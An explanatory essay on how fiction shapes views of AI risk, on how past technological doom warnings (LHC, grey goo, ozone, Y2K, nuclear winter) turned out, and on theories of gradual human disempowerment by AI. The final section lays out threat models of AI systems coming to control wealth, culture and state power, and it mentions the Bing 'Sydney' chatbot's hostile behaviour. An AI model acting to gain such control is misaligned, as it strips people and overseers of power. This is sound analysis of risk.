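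Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public on AI, conclude that campaigners should talk about nearer harms. They suggest that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but they did not test these explanations. The forced choice measured only which message people preferred, so a message could come last and still persuade many of them. The result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since someone can come to think a catastrophe slightly more plausible and still care more about keeping their job.

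### Absorption and availability

Psychologists have described two mechanisms that could make a story more influential than its evidence warrants. The first is absorption, in which people become so involved in a story that they may accept its contents as true of the real world without checking them.

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, reviews several experiments on whether stories change what people believe. In some of them, people read a story containing true and false statements, then used both kinds to answer a general-knowledge quiz. In 2014, a team led by David Rapp found that people did this less when the story had a fantastical setting. Readers may keep what they learn from science fiction partly separate from what they believe about the world, which would make the genre less misleading than realistic thrillers.

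Appel and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments with a complete science fiction film. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief and his household robot, or a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. Those with a clearer idea felt more personally connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later.

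This is evidence that a single film can have more than a momentary influence, though 56 students are too few to measure its size precisely. The researchers controlled which film each student saw but not how absorbed the student became, so the experiment is only indirect evidence that absorption matters. The experiment also suggests that fiction can make people more comfortable with machines. If films about lovable robots have the same effect on a larger audience, they could encourage the dependence that Forster and Williamson warned about.

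The second mechanism is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one of their experiments, most people thought K was more likely to be the first letter of an English word than the third. K is more common as the third letter in ordinary text, but words that begin with K are much easier to think of.

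A memorable film could work in the same way by supplying an example of something that has never happened. None of the experiments described here tests this directly. Trippenbach and colleagues use the heuristic to explain why news reports of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots drew so much public interest, but those deaths were real. Young and Carpenter's reminder comes closer to a test, because asking people about robot films should bring examples to mind. It had no significant effect on the general sample, but they measured support for a policy, and people can oppose a weapon without thinking a robot uprising likely.

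Hoes and Gilardi's headlines may have made catastrophes easier to imagine, or they may simply have given people new information. To separate these effects, researchers would need to show some people a film about machines taking over and others an unrelated film, then ask both groups to estimate the probability of a takeover.

Familiar films might even make people take a danger less seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that after decades of films about heroes and killer robots, audiences may associate an AI takeover with superhero villains and dismiss it. They did not test this, but it is a reason not to assume that a frightening film always increases fear.

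### *WarGames* and the computer-security directive

A film that hardly affects the average viewer could still affect policy if a political leader sees it. On 4 June 1983, the day after *WarGames* opened in cinemas, President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David. In the film, a teenager breaks into the main computer of NORAD, the North American air-defence command, and nearly starts a nuclear war.

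*'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (Kaplan, 2016) uses interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. The next Wednesday, Reagan described the plot at length to his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told Reagan that the problem was much worse than he thought. Memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government telecommunications and computers.

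Specialists had worried about the problem long before *WarGames*. Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, describes a 1967 paper in which Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, warned that anyone who broke into one part of a shared network could move through the rest. When the film's screenwriters doubted that their hero could reach a military computer by telephone, they consulted Ware, who had helped design NORAD's software. He told them it was possible, because some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

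Vessey took Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and friend of Ware's who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. Latham knew that the NSA was already breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and he expected those countries to do the same to the United States one day. He became the directive's main author. Reagan had learned of the risk from a film, but specialists in his own government already knew about it and could check what the film showed.

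Kaplan says that the film directly influenced policy. The surviving documents are consistent with that account but do not prove it. An official at the Central Intelligence Agency wrote a covering note, dated 7 September 1983, for an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official explained that a working group was rewriting a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group had first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and its draft significantly changed the policy's scope by covering computers as well.

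The timing suggests that the film may have had some influence, but officials also had ordinary reasons to revise the policy. The final text, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), says that the distinction between telecommunications and computer systems was disappearing, and names foreign governments, terrorists and criminals as threats. Neither version mentions the film, though a presidential directive would be unlikely to cite one. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Reagan Names Group To Stop Information Leaks* (1984), officials said Reagan had set up a Cabinet-level group, apparently the one the directive created, in response to intelligence about Soviet eavesdropping.

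*WarGames* probably brought the problem to the president's attention sooner, and it may be why the revised policy covered computers, but nobody can tell whether the directive would have appeared without it. The immediate effect was short-lived. The directive put the NSA in charge of securing private computers as well as government ones, and Congress passed a law overriding it because members were alarmed at giving a spy agency that role. Kaplan writes that senior officials then paid the subject little attention for about a dozen years, until a series of real intrusions during Bill Clinton's presidency.

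### *The Day After* and Reagan's diary

Reagan also saw *The Day After* that autumn, six weeks before the ABC network broadcast it on 20 November 1983. The film depicts the destruction of Lawrence, Kansas, in a nuclear war. In his diary entry for 10 October, he called it very effective and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". But he concluded that the United States must do everything it could to have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

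By 18 November 1983, Reagan was calling the film "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary and planning to turn it to his advantage. His secretary of state, George Shultz, would appear on ABC straight after the broadcast, and the administration would present the film as a reason to continue its existing policies. White House staff also tallied telephone comments about the film, and the Reagan Library still holds the tally sheets.

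Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as a film that influenced opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. Reagan's diary shows only that it upset him. Other things might explain any later change in his approach to the Soviet Union. In the same November entry, he described a "most sobering" briefing on the plans for a nuclear attack, and wrote that Soviet leaders were so afraid of being attacked that someone ought to reassure them. The scale of such a war was not news to him either. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* recounts that officials had prepared a briefing for him in early 1982, with an estimate that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence.

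Defence officials have since used the *Terminator* films in a similar way. Reynolds (2023) quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that could make decisions faster. Work used the films to raise the worry that a rival would build a military AI first, although a viewer might conclude that nobody should build one, because the AI in the films turns on humanity. Officials who refer to a film may have taken little from it except a vivid way to express what they already thought.

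### Who changes their mind

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that people are easiest to influence when they know little about a subject or have no settled opinion. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people imagined a future event in their own lives with the help of an AI co-writer, which was meant to make a distant risk feel close. After a scenario about cyberattacks on satellites, their support for protecting satellites was 0.54 standard deviations higher than that of people who had read an ordinary vignette. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers differ from person to person.) The difference was only 0.16 for science funding, possibly because people had firmer opinions on it, which followed their political ideology more closely.

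*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who had co-written a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. This group also gained the most confidence in their answers. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

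These people had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. They also heard an argument, with objections from a moderator, rather than a story. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits the satellite result. Few people have firm opinions about whether humanity could slowly lose control of its machines, so a good story could probably influence them more on that question than on taxes or abortion.

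The measured effects on most of the public are modest, and they come more from factual warnings than from fiction. Committed science fiction fans may respond more strongly, but nobody has separated the influence of the films from the interests that led fans to watch them. A story can have much larger consequences when it reaches someone who can order an investigation, as *WarGames* did. Vessey could answer Reagan's question within a week because specialists already knew how to break into a computer network. If a president asked the same question about "The Machine Stops", no specialist would have comparable experience of the collapse it describes.

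## Earlier warnings of technological catastrophe and how they turned out

People often answer a new warning of doom by listing old ones. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a political writer recalls childhood drills for nuclear war and later warnings about nuclear winter and climate change, and admits that this history led to doubts about the latest AI predictions. The writer still concludes that a run of failed predictions is no reason to dismiss the next one. How much the old warnings count against a new one depends on why the earlier disasters did not happen, and the reasons were very different in six well-known cases.

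### Refuted by calculation

In 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether one could set fire to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse. If that released enough energy to fuse the nitrogen further out, the fire would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb's design, went to discuss the danger with his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he argued it could not happen, and that Teller quickly agreed, as did Oppenheimer when he returned.

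Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. The two of them and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full calculation in August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear test. They compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose heat. If the air lost heat faster than fusion supplied it, the reaction would die out. Air loses heat this way because electrons in a very hot gas give off radiation, and most of it escapes because air is transparent to it.

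The three physicists had few measurements, so they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. For instance, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided. Even so, they found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature they considered. The ratio of loss to gain fell to its lowest, roughly 1.6, at about 100 billion degrees, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. They still recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

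Two physicists at another American weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more thorough analysis in 1979. They found that neither the air nor the sea could burn in this way. Igniting the sea would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the sea contains. By 1979 governments had also exploded hundreds of bombs in the atmosphere, evidence that the people at the first test did not have. Teller admitted in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at that test, because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts.

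The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where the physics laboratory CERN smashes protons together, raised a similar fear. Critics thought a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would settle inside the Earth and swallow it. In 2008, two critics, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, asked a court in Hawaii to stop the machine. The judge dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction without considering the physics, as the law professor Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*.

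Johnson also describes how physicists kept changing their reasons for believing that colliders were safe. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. Two years later, theorists calculated that if space has hidden extra dimensions, the LHC might make one every second. A CERN safety panel answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once by emitting radiation that Stephen Hawking had predicted in 1974 but nobody had observed. In 2004, William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called it an open question whether real black holes emit this radiation. Unruh told the *New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN now needed a safety argument that didn't depend on evaporation.

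Outsiders had some reason to distrust experts who sounded equally certain each time. But the argument CERN's physicists settled on in 2008 was stronger than the earlier ones, because it relied mainly on things astronomers can see. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, often strike the Earth with more energy than an LHC collision. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than 3 × 10²² such cosmic rays had hit the planet since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore already produced about 100,000 times as many of these collisions on Earth as the whole LHC programme would.

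This comparison had a gap. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there could be slow enough to stay inside the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the planet. The Earth would stop an electrically charged black hole anyway, but it might not stop a neutral one.

*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) examines the worst case, a black hole that is neutral and never evaporates. How fast it grew would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar form to a stronger, higher-dimensional one. If that distance were less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), the black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the Earth was destroyed. If it were more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes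 made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. But astronomers can see such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges together cover every possible distance, so the Earth would not be in danger at any of them.

By the end of 2025 the LHC had produced about 50 million billion collisions, according to heise online's *Large Hadron Collider enters winter break*. Engineers shut it down for a long upgrade on 27 June 2026 (CERN Courier, 2026). The safety argument does not automatically cover more powerful machines, so Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's collision energy.

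If the calculations were right, neither disaster could have happened. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a safety argument may contain a mistake, so some risk remains even when the calculated risk is almost zero. The calculations also relied on well-tested laws for how hot air cools or how a black hole grows. Nobody has comparable laws for how a society behaves as it hands more of its work to machines, so a similar calculation could not rule out a slow drift into dependence.

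### Withdrawn by the person who gave it

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such a machine escaped and could copy itself using ordinary matter, the copies might consume all life on Earth. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

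If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after 36 doublings in ten hours. Drexler calculated that the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of materials first. The doubling is correct, but it is not evidence that engineers could build the first machine or would have any reason to let it operate independently.

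In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix concluded that nanotechnology would not accidentally produce "grey goo", machines that copy themselves out of control. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler explains that machines that cannot copy themselves can manufacture things with molecular precision more simply and efficiently. A factory could make its products from fixed components, much as a car plant does, and contain nothing that could survive outside. He complained that talk of grey goo had frightened the public and distracted it from more serious issues. He and Phoenix still thought that someone could build a runaway replicator on purpose, but only through a long and difficult engineering effort.

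The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published a review of nanotechnology the following month. They found that nobody knew how to make a mechanical device of any size that could copy itself unaided. They advised the British government to concentrate on more immediate problems, such as whether tiny manufactured particles are toxic to breathe.

Nobody has built the machine that Drexler described in 1986, so the absence of grey goo doesn't show what would happen if somebody did. The revision removed the most likely route to an accident and left deliberate misuse as a remote possibility. It was persuasive because the dangerous design was also less useful, so manufacturers had no commercial reason to choose it. Dependence on machines is different because, as Butler's "Book of the Machines" pointed out, the people who rely on machines most heavily tend to do better than their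 rivals, at least for a while.

### Averted by action

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two reactions follow:

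Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Manufacturers disputed the theory for years. In 1985 scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their base at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted such a large loss, because researchers had overlooked reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds. Two years later, instruments on research aircraft measured high levels of chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the equations) where ozone was scarce.

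Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later tightened the limits until production almost stopped. United Nations scientists now expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing. That world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980.

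The warning about ozone depletion was correct, and people avoided the worst of the damage by acting on it. When people act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome alone can't show whether they removed a real danger or the danger never existed. This is the averted-disaster problem. Investigators need other evidence to tell the two cases apart. For ozone, they have the chemistry, the damage that occurred before the treaty took effect, and a simulation of the world without the treaty.

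The other evidence is much less clear for the Year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, explains that this was more worrying than an ordinary software error because it could make a great many systems fail at once. People feared losing electricity, water and their bank records on the same night. Y2K is the closest of the six warnings to the failure chain, and it involved the kind of shared cause that Manheim considers necessary for a collapse.

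*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites a government estimate that the United States spent about $100 billion on the Y2K problem. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns that the evidence for them is poor.

Engineers could look for faults in advance by setting clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator tried the same test in 1998, and the reactor's computers shut it down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. Such tests also showed that many devices had no problem. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that only about 10% used dates, and about 4% of those would have gone wrong.

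Some faults remained after the repairs. Thomas lists reports of 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries and describes how a botched repair left the Pentagon without satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the gravest case he describes, a computer system used by nine hospitals miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. But the Senate committee found no serious disruption anywhere, including in countries that had seemed badly unprepared.

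Before 1 January 2000, governments warned travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, and analysts expected many small businesses to fail. The countries and businesses that did little to prepare came through about as well as those that did a great deal. The economist John Quiggin had predicted this. In *Y2K*, he argues that only systems in which a wrong date would be critical needed special attention, and that everyone else should have fixed faults as they appeared.

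Defenders of the repairs reply that the laggards benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software companies distributed their corrections worldwide. Thomas adds that automated tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or more per line of code to a few cents, so late starters could catch up. The Senate committee found that many organisations had extra staff on duty that night or switched to manual operation. These replies explain why the laggards escaped, but they also support part of Quiggin's case because they imply that late, cheap measures were often enough.

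The most frightening prediction was about computer chips inside equipment such as lifts and pumps. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but tests later in 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. That fear seems to have been mostly mistaken, though the faults in hospital, bank and defence software were real.

Both sides had a stake in the answer. Thomas ran the international Y2K consultancy at the accounting firm Deloitte, the Senate committee was judging a programme it had promoted, and Quiggin was defending his own forecast. Quiggin notes that hardly anyone published peer-reviewed research on whether the money was well spent. The repairs certainly prevented many costly failures. There is little evidence that they prevented a collapse, partly because systems depended on one another less tightly than people had feared, and partly because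 staff could still do many jobs by hand.

### Still open

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues warned that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", in which smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for months. In many of their simulations of a war with several thousand megatons of explosives, light fell to a few per cent of normal and temperatures on land dropped to between −15°C and −25°C. Biologists who examined the results said they could not rule out human extinction.

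The original nuclear winter model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds and no oceans to warm the land. Later models included both, and their results were milder. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the likely effects were closer to a nuclear autumn. By 1990 Turco, Sagan and their colleagues had also lowered their estimate, to an average summer cooling of roughly 10°C to 20°C over land in the northern mid-latitudes, which would still ruin most harvests there.

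More recent models have worsened the outlook again in one respect, because they suggest the cooling would last for years. When sunlight warms soot, the surrounding air rises and carries the soot above the rain that would wash it out. In 2007 a team led by Alan Robock simulated a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found that the planet cooled by an average of 7°C to 8°C. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* describes a 2019 study as a replay of the 1983 calculation with modern climate models and updated assumptions about the war. In that study, summer temperatures fell below freezing in much of the northern hemisphere.

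Scientists disagree most about the amount of smoke. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot reached the upper atmosphere to cause lasting global cooling. Other groups assumed that about five million tonnes got there and found several years of damaging cold. Real fires have not settled the matter. Smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait in 1991 stayed low and had little effect on the world's climate, despite Sagan's fears, but satellite measurements cited by Schiff show that smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 kept rising through the stratosphere. Neither case shows directly how smoke from a burning city would behave.

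In 2021, the US Congress asked for an assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war, according to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), whose subtitle describes scientists as divided. The National Academies published the assessment as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Its expert committee was least certain about how cities would burn and how ecosystems and people would respond, the first and last steps in the causal chain. Uncertainty also builds up from one step to the next. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee wanted researchers to study the range of possible outcomes more and the extreme cases less.

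The 1983 prediction of nuclear winter described what would happen after a large nuclear war. No such war has happened since, so the prediction is untested, and The American Conservative's writer is wrong to count it among the apocalypses that failed to arrive.

### Counting false alarms

The argument from past false alarms treats each warning as a trial, like a toss of a coin, and observes that extinction has never come up. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what such a run can show. His *rule of succession* applies when someone knows nothing beforehand about how likely an event is. If the event has happened s times in n comparable trials, the probability that it happens next time is

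(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose someone collects 20 comparable alarms, none of which ended in extinction. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (0 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 1/22, or about 4.5%, that the next one will end in extinction.

The calculation assumes that p, the unknown chance that any one alarm ends in extinction, is at first equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The chance of escaping 20 times in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, so 20 escapes make high values of p much less plausible. The average value of p, weighted by how plausible each value now is, is 1/22.

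This is a weak bound on the risk, since few people would board an aircraft with a 4.5% chance of crashing. On the same assumptions, there is a 5% probability that p is above 13%. The rule would give a probability as low as one in a thousand only after 998 false alarms.

The figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, so it isn't an estimate of the actual danger either. Before any alarms, the rule gives a 50% chance that the first one ends in extinction, which is absurd. Statisticians sometimes use a different starting assumption that gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1, and this lowers the answer after 20 alarms to 2.4%. Someone with good independent reasons to put the danger at one in a million would hardly change that estimate after 20 false alarms. The most important evidence is about how a technology could cause extinction, and a count of false alarms doesn't provide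 any.

The six warnings are also poor trials. Only the bomb tests and the LHC created the conditions that people feared, and no catastrophe followed. The conditions feared in the grey goo and nuclear winter warnings have not occurred, and governments stopped ozone depletion partway through. The warnings about ozone depletion and Y2K were not about extinction. If all six counted as escapes, the rule would give a seventh warning a 1/8 chance (12.5%) of coming true, but that number would have little meaning.

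Counting averted disasters as false alarms is a further error. People responded to those alarms, sometimes at great expense, so we cannot infer from the outcomes what would happen if people dismissed the next alarm and did nothing. The ozone layer, for example, is a poor reason to ignore a new warning, because people averted that disaster by taking the warning seriously.

Butler's prediction, the oldest warning about dependence on machines, is hard to classify. No calculation has refuted it, and he set no date by which it could be proved wrong. The absence of a takeover so far is evidence against a quick one, but weaker evidence against a process that might take centuries.

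### The survivors' record

Observer selection is a problem for every argument from past survival. If any earlier warning of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so people who look back will always find that humanity survived, however dangerous their past was.

For example, suppose two theories about a past danger were equally plausible at first. Under one theory, the danger had a 90% chance of killing everyone, and under the other it had a 1% chance. Humanity survived. Ordinarily that would be strong evidence for the safer theory, because survival was 9.9 times as likely if it was true (99% against 10%), and the probability of the dangerous theory would drop from 50% to about 9%. But if an observer is bound to find that humanity survived, whichever theory is true, then survival is not evidence for either theory, and the probability stays at 50%.

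The effect undermines some of the reassurances about the LHC more than others. Ellis and colleagues also considered whether a collision could start a bubble of altered space that would expand and destroy the visible universe. They argued that, if so, cosmic rays would have started one long ago, yet the universe still exists. But if the universe had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars avoids this problem, because black holes could have destroyed distant stars without harming anyone on Earth. Astronomers might then have found such stars missing, but they did not.

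In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a way to avoid the problem for disasters that destroy whole planets. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe, before a disaster reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike less than once in a billion years.

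Some philosophers argue that observers can learn something from their own survival. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's very long survival is some evidence that it was never in great danger.

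The reply is that if there were enough firing squads, some prisoner would survive by luck and wonder why. Likewise, if the universe contains many civilisations, a few will survive even terrible odds. But each surviving prisoner knows that he himself survived, which is more specific than knowing that somebody did. Philosophers disagree about which of these facts an observer should reason from, so survival is probably better treated as weak evidence than as none.

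Near misses can also provide evidence about the risk of extinction. A hazard that could kill everyone would usually cause smaller disasters too, which leave witnesses. If a technology had often come close to wiping out humanity, survivors should find traces of catastrophes that killed a large share of the population.

Even if we ignore observer selection, the length of a survival record limits what it can show. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. If the annual risk had been as high as one in 14,000, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long.

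The record for machines is far shorter, with only 163 years since Butler's letter. If dependence on machines had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction each year, humanity would still have had an 85% chance of reaching 2026, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size. The early years are also the least informative about the present, because people in 1863 relied on machines for much less than they do now.

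## Theories of how people could gradually lose control to AI

Institutions have often treated people badly, but have always needed them. Factories needed workers, armies needed soldiers and newspapers needed readers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has protected people more than most realise, and that AI could remove it. If they are right, humanity's survival since Butler's letter is weak evidence that it will survive AI, because every earlier machine left institutions dependent on people.

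Kulveit and colleagues use the word *alignment* for how far a system gives people what they want, whether the system is a computer program or a whole economy. They make six claims:

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, which broadly give them what they want, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need their labour and thought.
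3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

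People could lose control in this way even if every AI program did exactly what its owner asked, without rebelling or conspiring with others. The argument's most original claim, that institutions serve people because they depend on them, is also the hardest to test, since nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share has stayed near that level for over a century. These figures reflect a loop in which firms pay people to work, people spend the money on what they want, and firms produce what people buy. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because somebody pays you for your own work.

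Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in arguing that AI might compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, which would leave few tasks to move to. Most people would then lose their wages, and with them their power as consumers.

Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI. A company that waits for human approval may lose business to one that lets software decide. A human expert takes years to train, but a program can be copied for the price of the computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Students and firms also have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes the machines more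 necessary. Competitive pressure may begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working with AI assistants could outcompete everyone else, even if the assistants pull their work away from human values.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy around them booms.

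People could become poorer in absolute terms if their share of a growing economy shrinks. Suppose people now receive all of an economy's income of 100. Later the economy grows to 1,000, but people receive only 20% of it, or 200, which is twice as much money as before. If automated industries have meanwhile bid up the price of food, land and energy to three times what it was, people can afford only two-thirds of the necessities they used to buy. Economic growth therefore doesn't guarantee that people can feed themselves.

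The example doesn't specify who receives the other 800. A small group of people might own the machines, and most of humanity would lose out to them. Or AI systems might come to control wealth themselves. Kulveit and colleagues consider both possibilities but stress the second, because economists have already written much about the first. But courts generally recognise only people and their organisations as owners, so either the law would have to change or the legal owners would have to lose control of their wealth for the second to happen.

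### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a kind of evolution, in which beliefs, customs, songs and stories compete to spread. Until now, they have all depended on people to survive. A useful recipe spreads because it helps the people who know it, whereas a cult that badly harms its members tends to die out. This limits how harmful an idea can become and still survive. If AI systems could create ideas, pass them on and choose between them, an idea might spread without benefiting people.

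Their early example is "Sydney", the name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in some conversations in early 2023. Sydney was volatile and sometimes hostile. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later AI models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the case showed that a pattern can last partly because machines can easily reproduce it. It did not show that a culture could survive without people to pass it on, since people spread the transcripts because they found them fascinating.

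Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the example of the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many Indigenous artists now have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within the modern states around them. Human culture could likewise flourish while machines produced most of what shaped society. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer understand the dominant culture, or AI systems would use them as a resource in ideological battles that humans could barely follow.

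*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Its main evidence is that social media recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, though researchers still disagree about how large those effects are. The process could also begin in the economy, since a company can replace its staff with AI to save money without anyone's values changing first.

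### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff public offices and fight wars. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers educated their people and gave them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

AI could weaken each of these constraints. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens were educated or content. Automated surveillance could detect a protest movement before it grew, and automated weapons could replace soldiers who might hesitate on moral grounds. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need another AI system to find out what their rights were. Elections could continue throughout these changes, even if politicians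 did not understand the options they were choosing between.

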